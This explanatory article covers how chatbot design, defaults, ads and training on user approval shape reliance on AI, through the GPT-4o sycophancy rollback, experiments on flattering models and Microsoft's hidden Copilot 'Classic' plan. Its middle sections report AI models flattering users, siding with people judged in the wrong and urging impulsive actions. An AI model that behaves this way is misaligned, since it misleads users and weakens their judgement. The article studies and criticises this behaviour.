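# How chatbots are designed for engagement and how their defaults lead users to accept AI answers

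## What chatbot defaults and engagement mean

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by typing or speaking to it in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models. These models learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, and can draft a letter, explain a contract or write a computer program on request. These chatbots are also commercial products, and their makers decide where they appear, whether they are on by default, how their replies sound and how each reply ends. These decisions affect how much people use AI and how readily they accept its answers.

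OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app.

Conversation was not always the usual way to use AI. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. He was troubled by how easily it created an illusion of understanding. Much of the AI that followed had no chat window. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, give the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and FourCastNet, which forecasts weather. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which CTV News describes as the company's first consumer product. Users could now type every kind of task into one text box, and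 they needed no training to do so. Ghosh and colleagues call what followed one of the sharpest shifts in recent computing towards a single style of interaction. They regret it and argue for more specialised tools.

### The model, its instructions and the interface

A chatbot product has three layers, and a company can shape the user's behaviour through any of them.

The trained model is underneath, and training gives it habits of length, tone and deference. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several such habits that can lead people to rely too heavily on a model: human-sounding phrasing, a confident tone, and *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

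Companies give a chatbot's model a *system prompt*, a set of written instructions placed before the user's first message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard these instructions, notes that they take precedence over what the user types, that companies generally do not publish them, and that most platforms tell the model to conceal them. Anthropic does publish a core version. Its *System prompts* page explains that Claude's website and phone apps insert the prompt at the start of every conversation to supply the current date and encourage certain behaviours, such as a particular format for computer code. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, so the same model can behave differently in two products. The published text is also incomplete, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who found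 that Claude receives further instructions for whichever features are on, such as memory and web search. He relied on Claude's own description for this list, and chatbots can misdescribe themselves.

The interface is the part the user sees, including buttons, menus, labels and warnings. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) collects examples. The chatbot Grok had a "Think" button advertised as able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and science. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, introduced itself as a "creative and helpful collaborator". Grok's warning about errors had been reduced to a short line saying that it can make mistakes. The paper interprets the reduction of such warnings as companies putting commercial interests ahead of caution. That may be right, but the examples don't show how users responded to what companies chose to display.

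Outsiders often cannot tell which layer produced a given behaviour. For example, a *follow-up offer* is a question, suggestion or teaser at the end of a reply that invites another message. The model may have learned to make such offers in training, the system prompt may call for them, or the interface may add suggestion buttons that the model had no part in.

### Three choices

Suppose Dana, who works for a housing association, has until five o'clock to write a two-page report on why tenants' complaints rose last year. When she opens her word processor, a panel beside the blank page already shows an option to generate a draft. She has to decide whether to use AI at all. She can easily ignore the panel, but to remove it permanently she may have to search through the settings.

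Dana pastes the complaint figures into a chatbot and asks for a draft. Seconds later she has two finished pages attributing the complaints to a backlog of repairs, and she must decide whether to accept that answer. A search engine would have given her a list of sources to compare. A chatbot usually gives one complete reply, and Ghosh and colleagues observe that the reply seldom indicates that it is open to dispute. To dispute it, Dana has to think of an objection herself, put it into words, and then judge whether the second answer is better than the first.

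Below the draft, the chatbot offers to turn the report into slides for the board. Dana can accept and continue the conversation, or close the window. The board may want slides, but if it doesn't, she may spend twenty minutes on something nobody asked for.

People can combine these choices in any way. Dana might use the chatbot all afternoon and verify every line, or use it once and copy the answer without reading it. A finding that a design makes people open a chatbot more often is therefore no evidence that they will believe it more or talk to it for longer.

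### Defaults and the cost of declining

A *default* is what happens if the user does nothing. In the standard example, an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, and more of them save because those who do nothing are enrolled. AI products have many defaults. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe one in Claude's memory, a feature that carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers and users of the free version, and off for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans. Even when memory is on, it leaves out topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them.

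This definition of a default is stricter than everyday usage. A chatbot on its own website is available but is not a default, because people have to visit it. The panel in Dana's word processor is a default because it appears without any action from her. If the software writes its draft straight into her document, the draft is also a default, since it stays there unless she deletes it. A draft in a separate chat window is not, because she has to copy it across. In an ordinary text chat, the conversation stops when the user stops typing, so a follow-up offer makes continuing easier but doesn't make it the default.

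The *difficulty of declining* a default is the time, steps, attention or discomfort it takes to switch AI off, reject or check its answer, or end the conversation. Discomfort matters because a person may find it awkward to break off an exchange with something that writes like a friend, even when closing the window takes one click.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word *nudge* for initiatives that "steer people in particular directions" while leaving them free "to go their own way". A panel that opens by itself and that Dana can dismiss permanently with one click is a nudge. If the switch is four menus deep, or the panel comes back after every update, she is still formally free to refuse, but the design has made refusing harder. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer call a design "asymmetric" when it places unequal burdens on the user's choices, in a scheme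 reproduced in slides on deceptive design that the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) makes available. Asymmetry is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed number of clicks at which a nudge becomes an obstacle.

A *dark pattern*, in the broad sense, is a design that deceives or manipulates users, or works against their interests. The definitions in the ACM slides differ considerably. In 2013 the designer Harry Brignull described interfaces "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things they might not otherwise do". In 2020 Narayanan and colleagues did not require trickery and included any interface that benefits an online service by leading users into decisions they might not otherwise make, which would also cover much ordinary advertising. Legal definitions are narrower. Californian privacy law covers designs that substantially subvert or impair a user's autonomy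 or choice, whatever the business intended, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that materially distort or impair it. Any estimate of how common dark patterns are therefore depends partly on the definition, including the finding by Di Geronimo and colleagues, cited in the slides, that 95% of 240 popular smartphone apps contained at least one. That study covered apps in general, and researchers have since catalogued dark patterns in chatbots specifically.

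A default isn't necessarily a dark pattern. The pension plan relies on inertia, as Dana's panel does, but most people would say it serves the employee. To judge a default, one has to know who benefits from it and how hard it is to opt out.

*Friction* is effort, delay or a limit that somebody deliberately adds to an interaction. Designers of consumer software usually try to remove it, but Ibrahim and colleagues say that frictionless interfaces can foster too much reliance because they suggest to users that checking is unnecessary. A word processor could add friction by requiring Dana to write her own explanation for the complaints before it showed her the chatbot's. Friction can also make it harder to decline the chatbot's help, as when users have to go through extra menus to turn it off.

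### Relying on an answer

Suppose the draft is wrong. Complaints rose because the association changed how it counted them, and a note in Dana's files records the change. If she submits the paragraph about repairs anyway, that is *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable when the user could have done better. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the term refers to behaviour. Trust is a state of mind, and a person can act on a chatbot's answer without much trust in it, for instance to save time or reduce a workload. The researchers also distinguish overreliance, which happens on a particular occasion, from *overdependence*, a lasting pattern in which someone substitutes the system for their own judgement and learning. The opposite of overreliance is *underreliance*, in which someone rejects a correct answer out of distrust and loses the benefit of the tool.

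One suspected cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Psychologists described it in the 1990s, long before chatbots, so fluent conversation cannot be its only cause, though Ibrahim and colleagues think fluency makes it worse.

*Cognitive offloading* means giving part of a mental task to something outside one's head while still reasoning for oneself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gives the examples of writing something down and setting a reminder, and *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) adds the spell-checker. Handing work to a tool is not a mistake in itself. *Cognitive surrender* is a newer term, which Shaw and Nave (2026) use in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 participants.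 They write that a person who surrenders "no longer constructs an answer, but adopts one generated by an external system".

If Dana asks a chatbot to total each month's complaints and then works out for herself why March was so bad, she is offloading arithmetic. If she asks the same chatbot why complaints rose and pastes in the reply after a glance, she has surrendered the question her report was meant to answer.

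Surrender and overreliance overlap, but only overreliance requires the answer to be wrong or unsuitable. If the repairs explanation had been correct, Dana would still have surrendered, but her report would have been fine.

The line between offloading and surrender is also harder to draw in practice than in the definitions. A pasted paragraph looks the same whether the user spent ten minutes evaluating it or none, and "minimal" scrutiny has no fixed threshold. Researchers have not settled on the vocabulary either. *Designing Against Deskilling* uses "offloading" for both and distinguishes a harmful kind, "answer offloading", in which learners hand over the work that a task exists to teach them. On that view, the harm depends on the purpose of the task, so a student who has a machine solve an equation may lose something that an accountant does not.

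### Why heavy use proves little

*Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured by messages sent, length of sessions and return visits. Companies treat it as a sign of success, though it does not measure how much users benefit. In one announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT led its rivals in web visits, mobile sessions and total time spent, and credited a new model with "record engagement".

Some usage figures are poor measures even of habit. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) points out in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that anyone who opens the Gemini app once in a month counts as a monthly user, so Google's monthly total and OpenAI's weekly one are not comparable. Google also builds Gemini into its search engine, Chrome browser, office software and Android phones, where people come across it without downloading anything. The Gemini app's billion users do not include people who encounter AI inside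 Google Search or Gmail. Rijo adds that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave no figure for daily use.

Even better counts would not show whether the chatbot helped. If Dana sent twenty messages, she may have been testing the draft line by line, fixing a series of bad answers, or following offers she didn't need. A single message could mean that the chatbot solved her problem at once or that she copied the first thing it produced. Time saved is also an unreliable measure. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built from them.

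People's opinions of AI do not follow their use of it either. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that record while public sentiment about AI was getting worse, and Ghosh and colleagues cite Pew surveys in which even Americans who use AI often regard its development as more harmful than beneficial. People can worry about what AI will do to society and still find it useful for writing a report, or they may use it because an employer expects them to, so this gap is not evidence of manipulation.

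To learn how a design affects users, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to different versions of a product and measure what they produced, learned or wanted, as well as how long they used it.

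## How the pursuit of engagement shapes a chatbot's replies

A business goal shapes a chatbot's replies through several steps. The company chooses which metrics to track, compares versions of its model on them, collects ratings from users, trains the model partly on those ratings, and releases the result. OpenAI has described the later steps in some detail, mainly because one of its updates went wrong in April 2025. How revenue goals influence the choice of metrics is less well documented, and much of what critics say about it is inference.

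### What an extra message is worth

OpenAI sells subscriptions to consumers and contracts to businesses, and it charges programmers based on how much they use its models. Since February 2026 it has also sold ads in ChatGPT. How it earns money from a user determines what it gains when that user sends an extra message.

When a user pays a flat monthly fee, extra messages earn the company nothing more that month and add to its computing costs. The company profits when the user renews, so it has a reason to make the chatbot both useful and habit-forming. On a free version without ads, messages are a cost unless the user later subscribes or their feedback improves the model. If the free version has ads, each message is another chance to show an ad and gives the company a little more information about what the user might buy.

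*ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and the estimated cost of its computing power at more than $9 billion. Some of that computing goes to training models rather than answering messages, but the expense helps explain why the company limits heavy use even by people who pay. Under limits OpenAI announced in September 2026, Plus subscribers can talk to ChatGPT's main voice model for up to three hours a day. A $100 monthly plan allows 15 hours, and a $200 plan has no limit. Few people want to talk to a chatbot for more than three hours a day, so the Plus cap restrains only the heaviest users.

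Ads offset some of that cost. Willison noted in January 2026 that OpenAI planned to test them on the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, and to keep them off more expensive plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. By late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cites OpenAI's chief financial officer as saying the rate reached $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, up from $2 billion before the holidays. These rates project a recent period's revenue over a full year, so a shopping spike inflates them.

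Axios (2026) cites a forecast by WPP Media, an advertising group, that ads in generative AI will bring in $100 billion worldwide by 2030, and reports that much of the money will probably go to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has attacked OpenAI in Super Bowl commercials. AIChief reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by calling Anthropic "dishonest" and accusing it of making an expensive product for "rich people". Altman's defence of free access has some merit, because somebody has to pay for the computing that free users consume.

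ChatGPT's ads make money somewhat differently from those on social media, where more minutes of scrolling meant more ads on the screen. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that interprets what the user intends over several turns of conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI says that in most campaigns advertisers now pay per click or bid for an outcome, such as a sale. A user who spends five minutes choosing accounting software may therefore earn the company more than one who spends an hour talking about a breakup. Longer conversations still help if they give the system more evidence of what someone wants, and OpenAI says the system uses the context of the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, of earlier ones. The company also says ads never influence ChatGPT's answers,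 but even if that is so, it has a new reason to prefer conversations that lead towards a purchase.

### From business goal to score

In an essay on its business model, OpenAI reports record numbers of weekly and daily users and attributes the growth to a "flywheel" in which computing, research, products and revenue reinforce one another. The essay is good evidence that OpenAI tracks return visits, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI would hold a fall in daily users against a version of the model that gave better answers.

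OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company runs A/B tests before a release, giving a small number of users the new version while others keep the old one. It then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and "usage patterns". The company doesn't define "usage patterns", but they presumably include how often people use the product.

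A toy example, with invented numbers, shows how a small weight on continued use can change which reply a company prefers. Suppose the company scores replies like this:

score = quality + *w* × continuation

Quality runs from 0 to 1, continuation is the chance that the user sends another message, and *w* is the weight the company puts on continuation. Reply A fully explains the complaints to Dana. Reply B is a little worse but leaves something unresolved, so she is more likely to write back.

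| | Quality | Chance of continuation | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Reply B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

Reply B scores higher when 0.8 + 0.6*w* is greater than 0.9 + 0.2*w*, which means *w* must exceed 0.25. In general, the threshold is the gap in quality divided by the gap in continuation, so when two replies are almost equally good, even a tiny weight on continuation is enough to favor the one with the higher continuation score.

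Computing costs have the opposite effect. If the company subtracts 0.1 for every continuation it pays for, *w* must exceed 0.35 before B scores higher. With a flat subscription, that cost could cancel the benefit entirely, while ad revenue would tend to raise *w*.

OpenAI has not said that it uses any such formula. It lists some of the questions behind its training scores, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, but the list doesn't include continuation. The company also can't observe quality directly, though the example assumes it can. If it relies on users' ratings, and users overrate B by 0.15 because it flatters them, B appears to have a quality of 0.95 and wins even when *w* is zero.

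### How training on approval produces sycophancy

After a model has learned to produce text, its makers train it to produce the replies they want. It first learns to imitate good examples. In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls *reward signals*, and says that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Such scores often come from a *preference model*, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who's in Charge?* as a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

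Suppose Dana tells the chatbot she is sure that slow repairs explain the complaints. The chatbot could agree and add supporting detail, or it could point out that her association changed how it counts complaints. She has not yet checked anything, and the first reply is more pleasant to read, so she gives it a thumbs-up. She discovers the mistake the next week, but by then her rating is already in the data. If many users rate replies that agree with them even slightly higher, training steadily pushes the model towards agreement, although neither the users nor the company asked for this.

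This mechanism could occur even at a charity that wasn't pursuing engagement and simply wanted satisfied users. Commercial pressure matters if it makes a company rely more on approval data or take longer to correct the result because the numbers look good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is the clearest public case of the pursuit of engagement shaping a chatbot's replies. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

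Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test appeared to like the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of OpenAI's explanations.

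OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had previously limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. It published this explanation within days of the rollback and called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so their exact contribution remains uncertain. The explanation does establish that user approval played a part in both the training and the decision to release the update. It does not connect the update to revenue or time spent.

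OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding it. OpenAI did not enforce the rule through its training scores or release tests.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early trials of some updates and to explain more fully what each update changed. These promises concern procedure, and OpenAI set no public limit on how often a model may flatter users. Training methods have changed too. Sharma and colleagues write that companies now often add artificial training examples based on written specifications of good behaviour,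 although human feedback still plays a central part.

### Do users prefer the flattering reply?

The GPT-4o case did not show whether people like sycophancy in general or only liked one version in a short test. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with a survey of models and three experiments.

The researchers first gave 11 models 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or might do. On average, the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. Some prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family.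 ChatGPT now uses newer models, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots.

The three experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers designed one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models and another version not to be sycophantic.

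People who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and one of the imagined disputes, they also trusted the sycophantic model more, and their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it more highly, but the flattery swayed those who believed it came from an AI just as much.

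This is strong evidence that sycophancy can raise the ratings companies use in training. The evidence on engagement is weaker, because participants said they would return but nobody recorded whether they did. The experiments also compared only endorsement and disapproval, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. A reply that disagrees but takes the user's feelings seriously might be rated as highly as flattery, in which case companies would not have to choose between honesty and good ratings.

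Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, searched real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for what they call *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for ready-made messages to send to a partner and appeared to send them word for word. The researchers used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations and found the most common severe form of disempowerment potential in fewer than one in a thousand.

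The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In the much rarer cases where the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings were still above average if users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their own values or judgement. The researchers note that conversations of this last kind often contained expressions of regret.

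Only some users leave ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the data can't show that people liked the risky part. A person in distress may be grateful for any patient reply. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would pass this preference on to the model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had a Claude model produce 32 replies to each. From larger and larger groups of these replies, they selected the one that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies among those selected did not change substantially as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had favoured them. So a preference model trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness did not simply copy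 the users' ratings, but it didn't correct for them either.

Some writers treat the commercial explanation as settled. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, call the tendency to validate users "a product of engagement-maximizing design choices". They cite Cheng and colleagues, who measured how people respond to flattery but did not examine how any company set its training goals. Cheng and colleagues also argue that developers have little incentive to curb a behaviour that attracts users. That is plausible, but it is not evidence of what developers decided, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that its test users had liked.

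### What companies say they optimise

Three months after the rollback, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. When it announced ads the following January, its principles included a more direct promise: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Reece, a blogger, doubted that the promise would last, because a company that earns money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them. Critics also point to OpenAI's leadership. Digiday notes that Fidji Simo, whom OpenAI hired in 2025 to run its applications, had earlier launched advertising in Facebook's news feed, though an executive's career is weak evidence of what a training process rewards.

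Testing the promise would require data on how long people spend on comparable tasks, whether that time grew after ads arrived, and whether it grew more on the plans with ads. OpenAI's announcements give user totals instead. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ad trial had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures and did not define the metrics. OpenAI has also boasted of leading its rivals in total time spent. The boast makes the promise harder to take on trust, although it doesn't show that OpenAI trains its model to increase that time.

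The promise is also narrow. A company could keep it and still optimise for return visits, which OpenAI says it tracks. OpenAI defends this by saying that daily, weekly or monthly returns show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

Return visits can be good evidence that a chatbot is useful. People go back to a reliable dictionary or a competent mechanic because it helped them last time. A return visit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, which records a momentary feeling, because by then the person has had time to use the answer and may have found out that it was wrong. Users can also easily try rival chatbots, and subscribers who get nothing for their money can cancel. If a user comes back every month because the chatbot's sums are always right, those visits do measure something the user values.

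Return visits are a better guide to usefulness when users find out whether the answer was good, so they are more informative for spreadsheets than for personal advice. Dana's manager will tell her if a total is wrong, but someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never learn whether the answer was good. Participants in the live-chat experiment were keener to return to the model that had told them they were right. In the Claude data, too, people who came to believe something false kept giving good ratings, and ratings fell mainly when users could see that they had made a mistake.

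## AI help that is switched on by default and the work of declining it

When a search engine, note-taking app or office suite has AI built in, Dana's first choice changes from whether to use AI to whether to dismiss it or turn it off.

### How companies put AI in the user's path

Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) documented this change in *Imposing AI*. For four months from September 2024, the three researchers, who are based in France, saved a screenshot or description of each new AI feature they met in existing software. They also asked colleagues, friends, family and users of the social network Mastodon for examples. They collected 90 examples from 53 interfaces, including some made by Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. They then grouped the examples by strategy and compared the groups with a published catalogue of deceptive designs.

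The researchers regard generative AI as environmentally harmful, and they gathered examples that they and their contacts happened to notice. They acknowledge that the collection is not representative, so they give no percentages. It is good evidence that these designs existed, but not of how common they were or how users responded.

Many of the examples make AI hard to miss. In Notion, an app for notes and databases, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar, and when a user selected text, the buttons closest to the cursor were AI features. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar, in pop-up hints and whenever the user selected text. Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI and, after they closed it, a second one for the same feature.

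Messaging apps present the assistant as if it were a person. Snapchat listed its assistant among the user's contacts and kept it at the top, where nobody could remove it, while inactive conversations with friends moved down the list. WhatsApp added Meta's AI to the search bar that people already used to find contacts and old messages.

Most of these designs are not strictly defaults. Snapchat's assistant, for example, takes up space on the screen but writes nothing until the user types to it. Other products produced AI output without a request from the user. Notion put an "AI summary" field in every new database, the exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts, and YouTube began dubbing videos automatically.

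Some designs also cause people to use AI by accident. Pressing the space bar in Notion could open its assistant, whereas other commands required a slash, which people type far less often. A company that counts how often people open an assistant will include these accidental openings unless it excludes them.

### Counting the steps

The number of actions a user needs to decline an AI feature is one measure of how hard the product makes it. The table below counts these actions for four features that Beignon and colleagues recorded in late 2024. It also includes the steps that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) described for declining Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* (October 2025). Companies can change their menus at any time, so the counts apply only to those dates.

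| Feature | Steps to get it | To avoid it once | To stop it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notion's AI summary field | 0 | Choose "ignore property" in that database | No route recorded |
| Strava's AI comments | 0 | No control | No control |
| YouTube's automatic dubbing | 0 | Switch it off in that video | No control found |
| X's use of personal data to train AI | 0 | Does not apply | 5 steps |
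| Microsoft 365 home plan with Copilot | 0, at renewal | Does not apply | At least 3 steps |

Besides the number of steps, unfamiliar labels and temporary opt-outs make AI features harder to decline. Notion users could remove any other field with "delete property", but the AI field offered only "ignore property", so someone looking for "delete" wouldn't find it. Google Play let users turn an AI feature off only temporarily. Beignon and colleagues found that companies often worded refusals as "maybe later", which takes one click but has to be repeated.

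Even a setting that looks permanent may not last. The researchers wrote their paper in Overleaf, an online editor that had begun showing them AI writing suggestions a few months earlier. They had dismissed the suggestions, but asked how they could trust that Overleaf would keep letting them do so. Overleaf runs on its maker's servers, so the company can change the product for every user at once.

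Software on a user's own computer can also change. Marks (2026), in *Microsoft is quietly reinstalling Copilot on Windows 11*, reported in June that Microsoft had resumed installing Copilot automatically. If an app can return after a user deletes it, the user may have to delete it again. Nobody seems to have tracked AI settings through a year of updates to see how many stay off, though this would be simple to do.

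### Microsoft's "Classic" plan

Microsoft's home subscriptions, which include Word, Excel and Outlook, are the best-documented case of an AI default because regulators have examined the company's emails and prices. On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to these subscriptions in Australia and announced higher prices, which existing subscribers would pay from their next renewal. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

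Microsoft used two emails and a blog post to tell subscribers on automatic renewal about the change. According to the ACCC, these gave people the impression that they could either accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a third option, a "Classic" plan with the old features, the old price and no Copilot. To find it, a subscriber had to open the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription". The Classic plan appeared on the next page.

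The Classic plan was hard to reach even though it took only three steps, fewer than turning off data training on X. Subscribers didn't know the plan existed, and the only path to it began with a button that appeared to end their access to Word, so anyone who wanted to keep the software had good reason not to press it.

The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers and deliberately hidden the Classic plan to keep more of them on the expensive one. The following month Microsoft (2025) apologised, saying it could have been clearer about the plan "with subscribers, not just to those who opted to cancel". It offered refunds to eligible customers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. The law firm Maddocks (2025) reported that the refund was not part of a settlement and the ACCC was still seeking penalties.

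Microsoft kept Copilot as the default in its apology email offering refunds. It told subscribers who wanted to stay on the Copilot plan that "no action is needed", while those who wanted their money back had to switch to the Classic plan, which might not receive new features. The number of people who switched after reading this email would give a rough idea of how many had been paying for Copilot only because they hadn't known of an alternative.

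Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) summarised on July 20. The company accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, so adding Copilot was ordinary progress, not a separate product. It calls the Classic plan a "retention offer", a temporary deal that a business would naturally show only to customers about to leave. It also points out that its emails explained how to manage or cancel a subscription, and that a blog post and a support article in January 2025 did describe the Classic plan.

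Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments. Australian courts consider the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary customer, and a company that lists a customer's choices but omits a cheaper one may be telling a half-truth. The firm adds that a switch for disabling Copilot, available from January 2025, would not necessarily fix the problem with the earlier emails. Subscribers who turned Copilot off still needed the Classic plan to get the old price. The court had not ruled when the firm wrote.

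Regulators in other countries have followed. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on July 27, 2026. Its case page says it is gathering evidence until December and has made no finding yet. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the annual UK price of a Personal plan as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without. Italy's competition authority has also opened an investigation, according to PlayGround.ru's *Италия начала расследование против Microsoft*.

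### Why people stay with a default

The Microsoft case shows that people can keep a default because they have never heard of the alternative. Inertia also keeps people with a default. Dana may know that she can remove the AI panel from her word processor, but finding the setting would take five minutes, while ignoring the panel takes only a second each time. She puts the job off, perhaps for years, even though the seconds eventually add up to more than five minutes. A default can also look like advice. If the panel came with the software, Dana may assume that somebody competent decided most people should have it.

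Psychologists and economists have measured how strongly defaults affect choices in other areas. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. As a rough guide, if half of people would choose an option when they have to ask for it, an effect of that size means about three quarters would choose it when it is the default. Effects varied widely between studies. They were larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option.

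These averages may be too high, because journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, estimated the average effect of all nudges, including defaults, at 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average of 0.04, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to barely 52%. That average combines defaults with weaker measures such as reminders and labels. The reanalysis did not settle whether the group of nudges that includes defaults works on average, and results varied so much that some nudges could still work well.

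The figure of 0.68 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of switching on an AI feature by default. This research is mainly about matters such as health, consumer purchases and the environment, where a default often determines the outcome, as it does with the pension plan. Microsoft's automatic renewal is closer to the pension plan, but an AI panel that opens by itself determines much less, since Dana can ignore it and start typing.

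### What happens when search shows an AI summary

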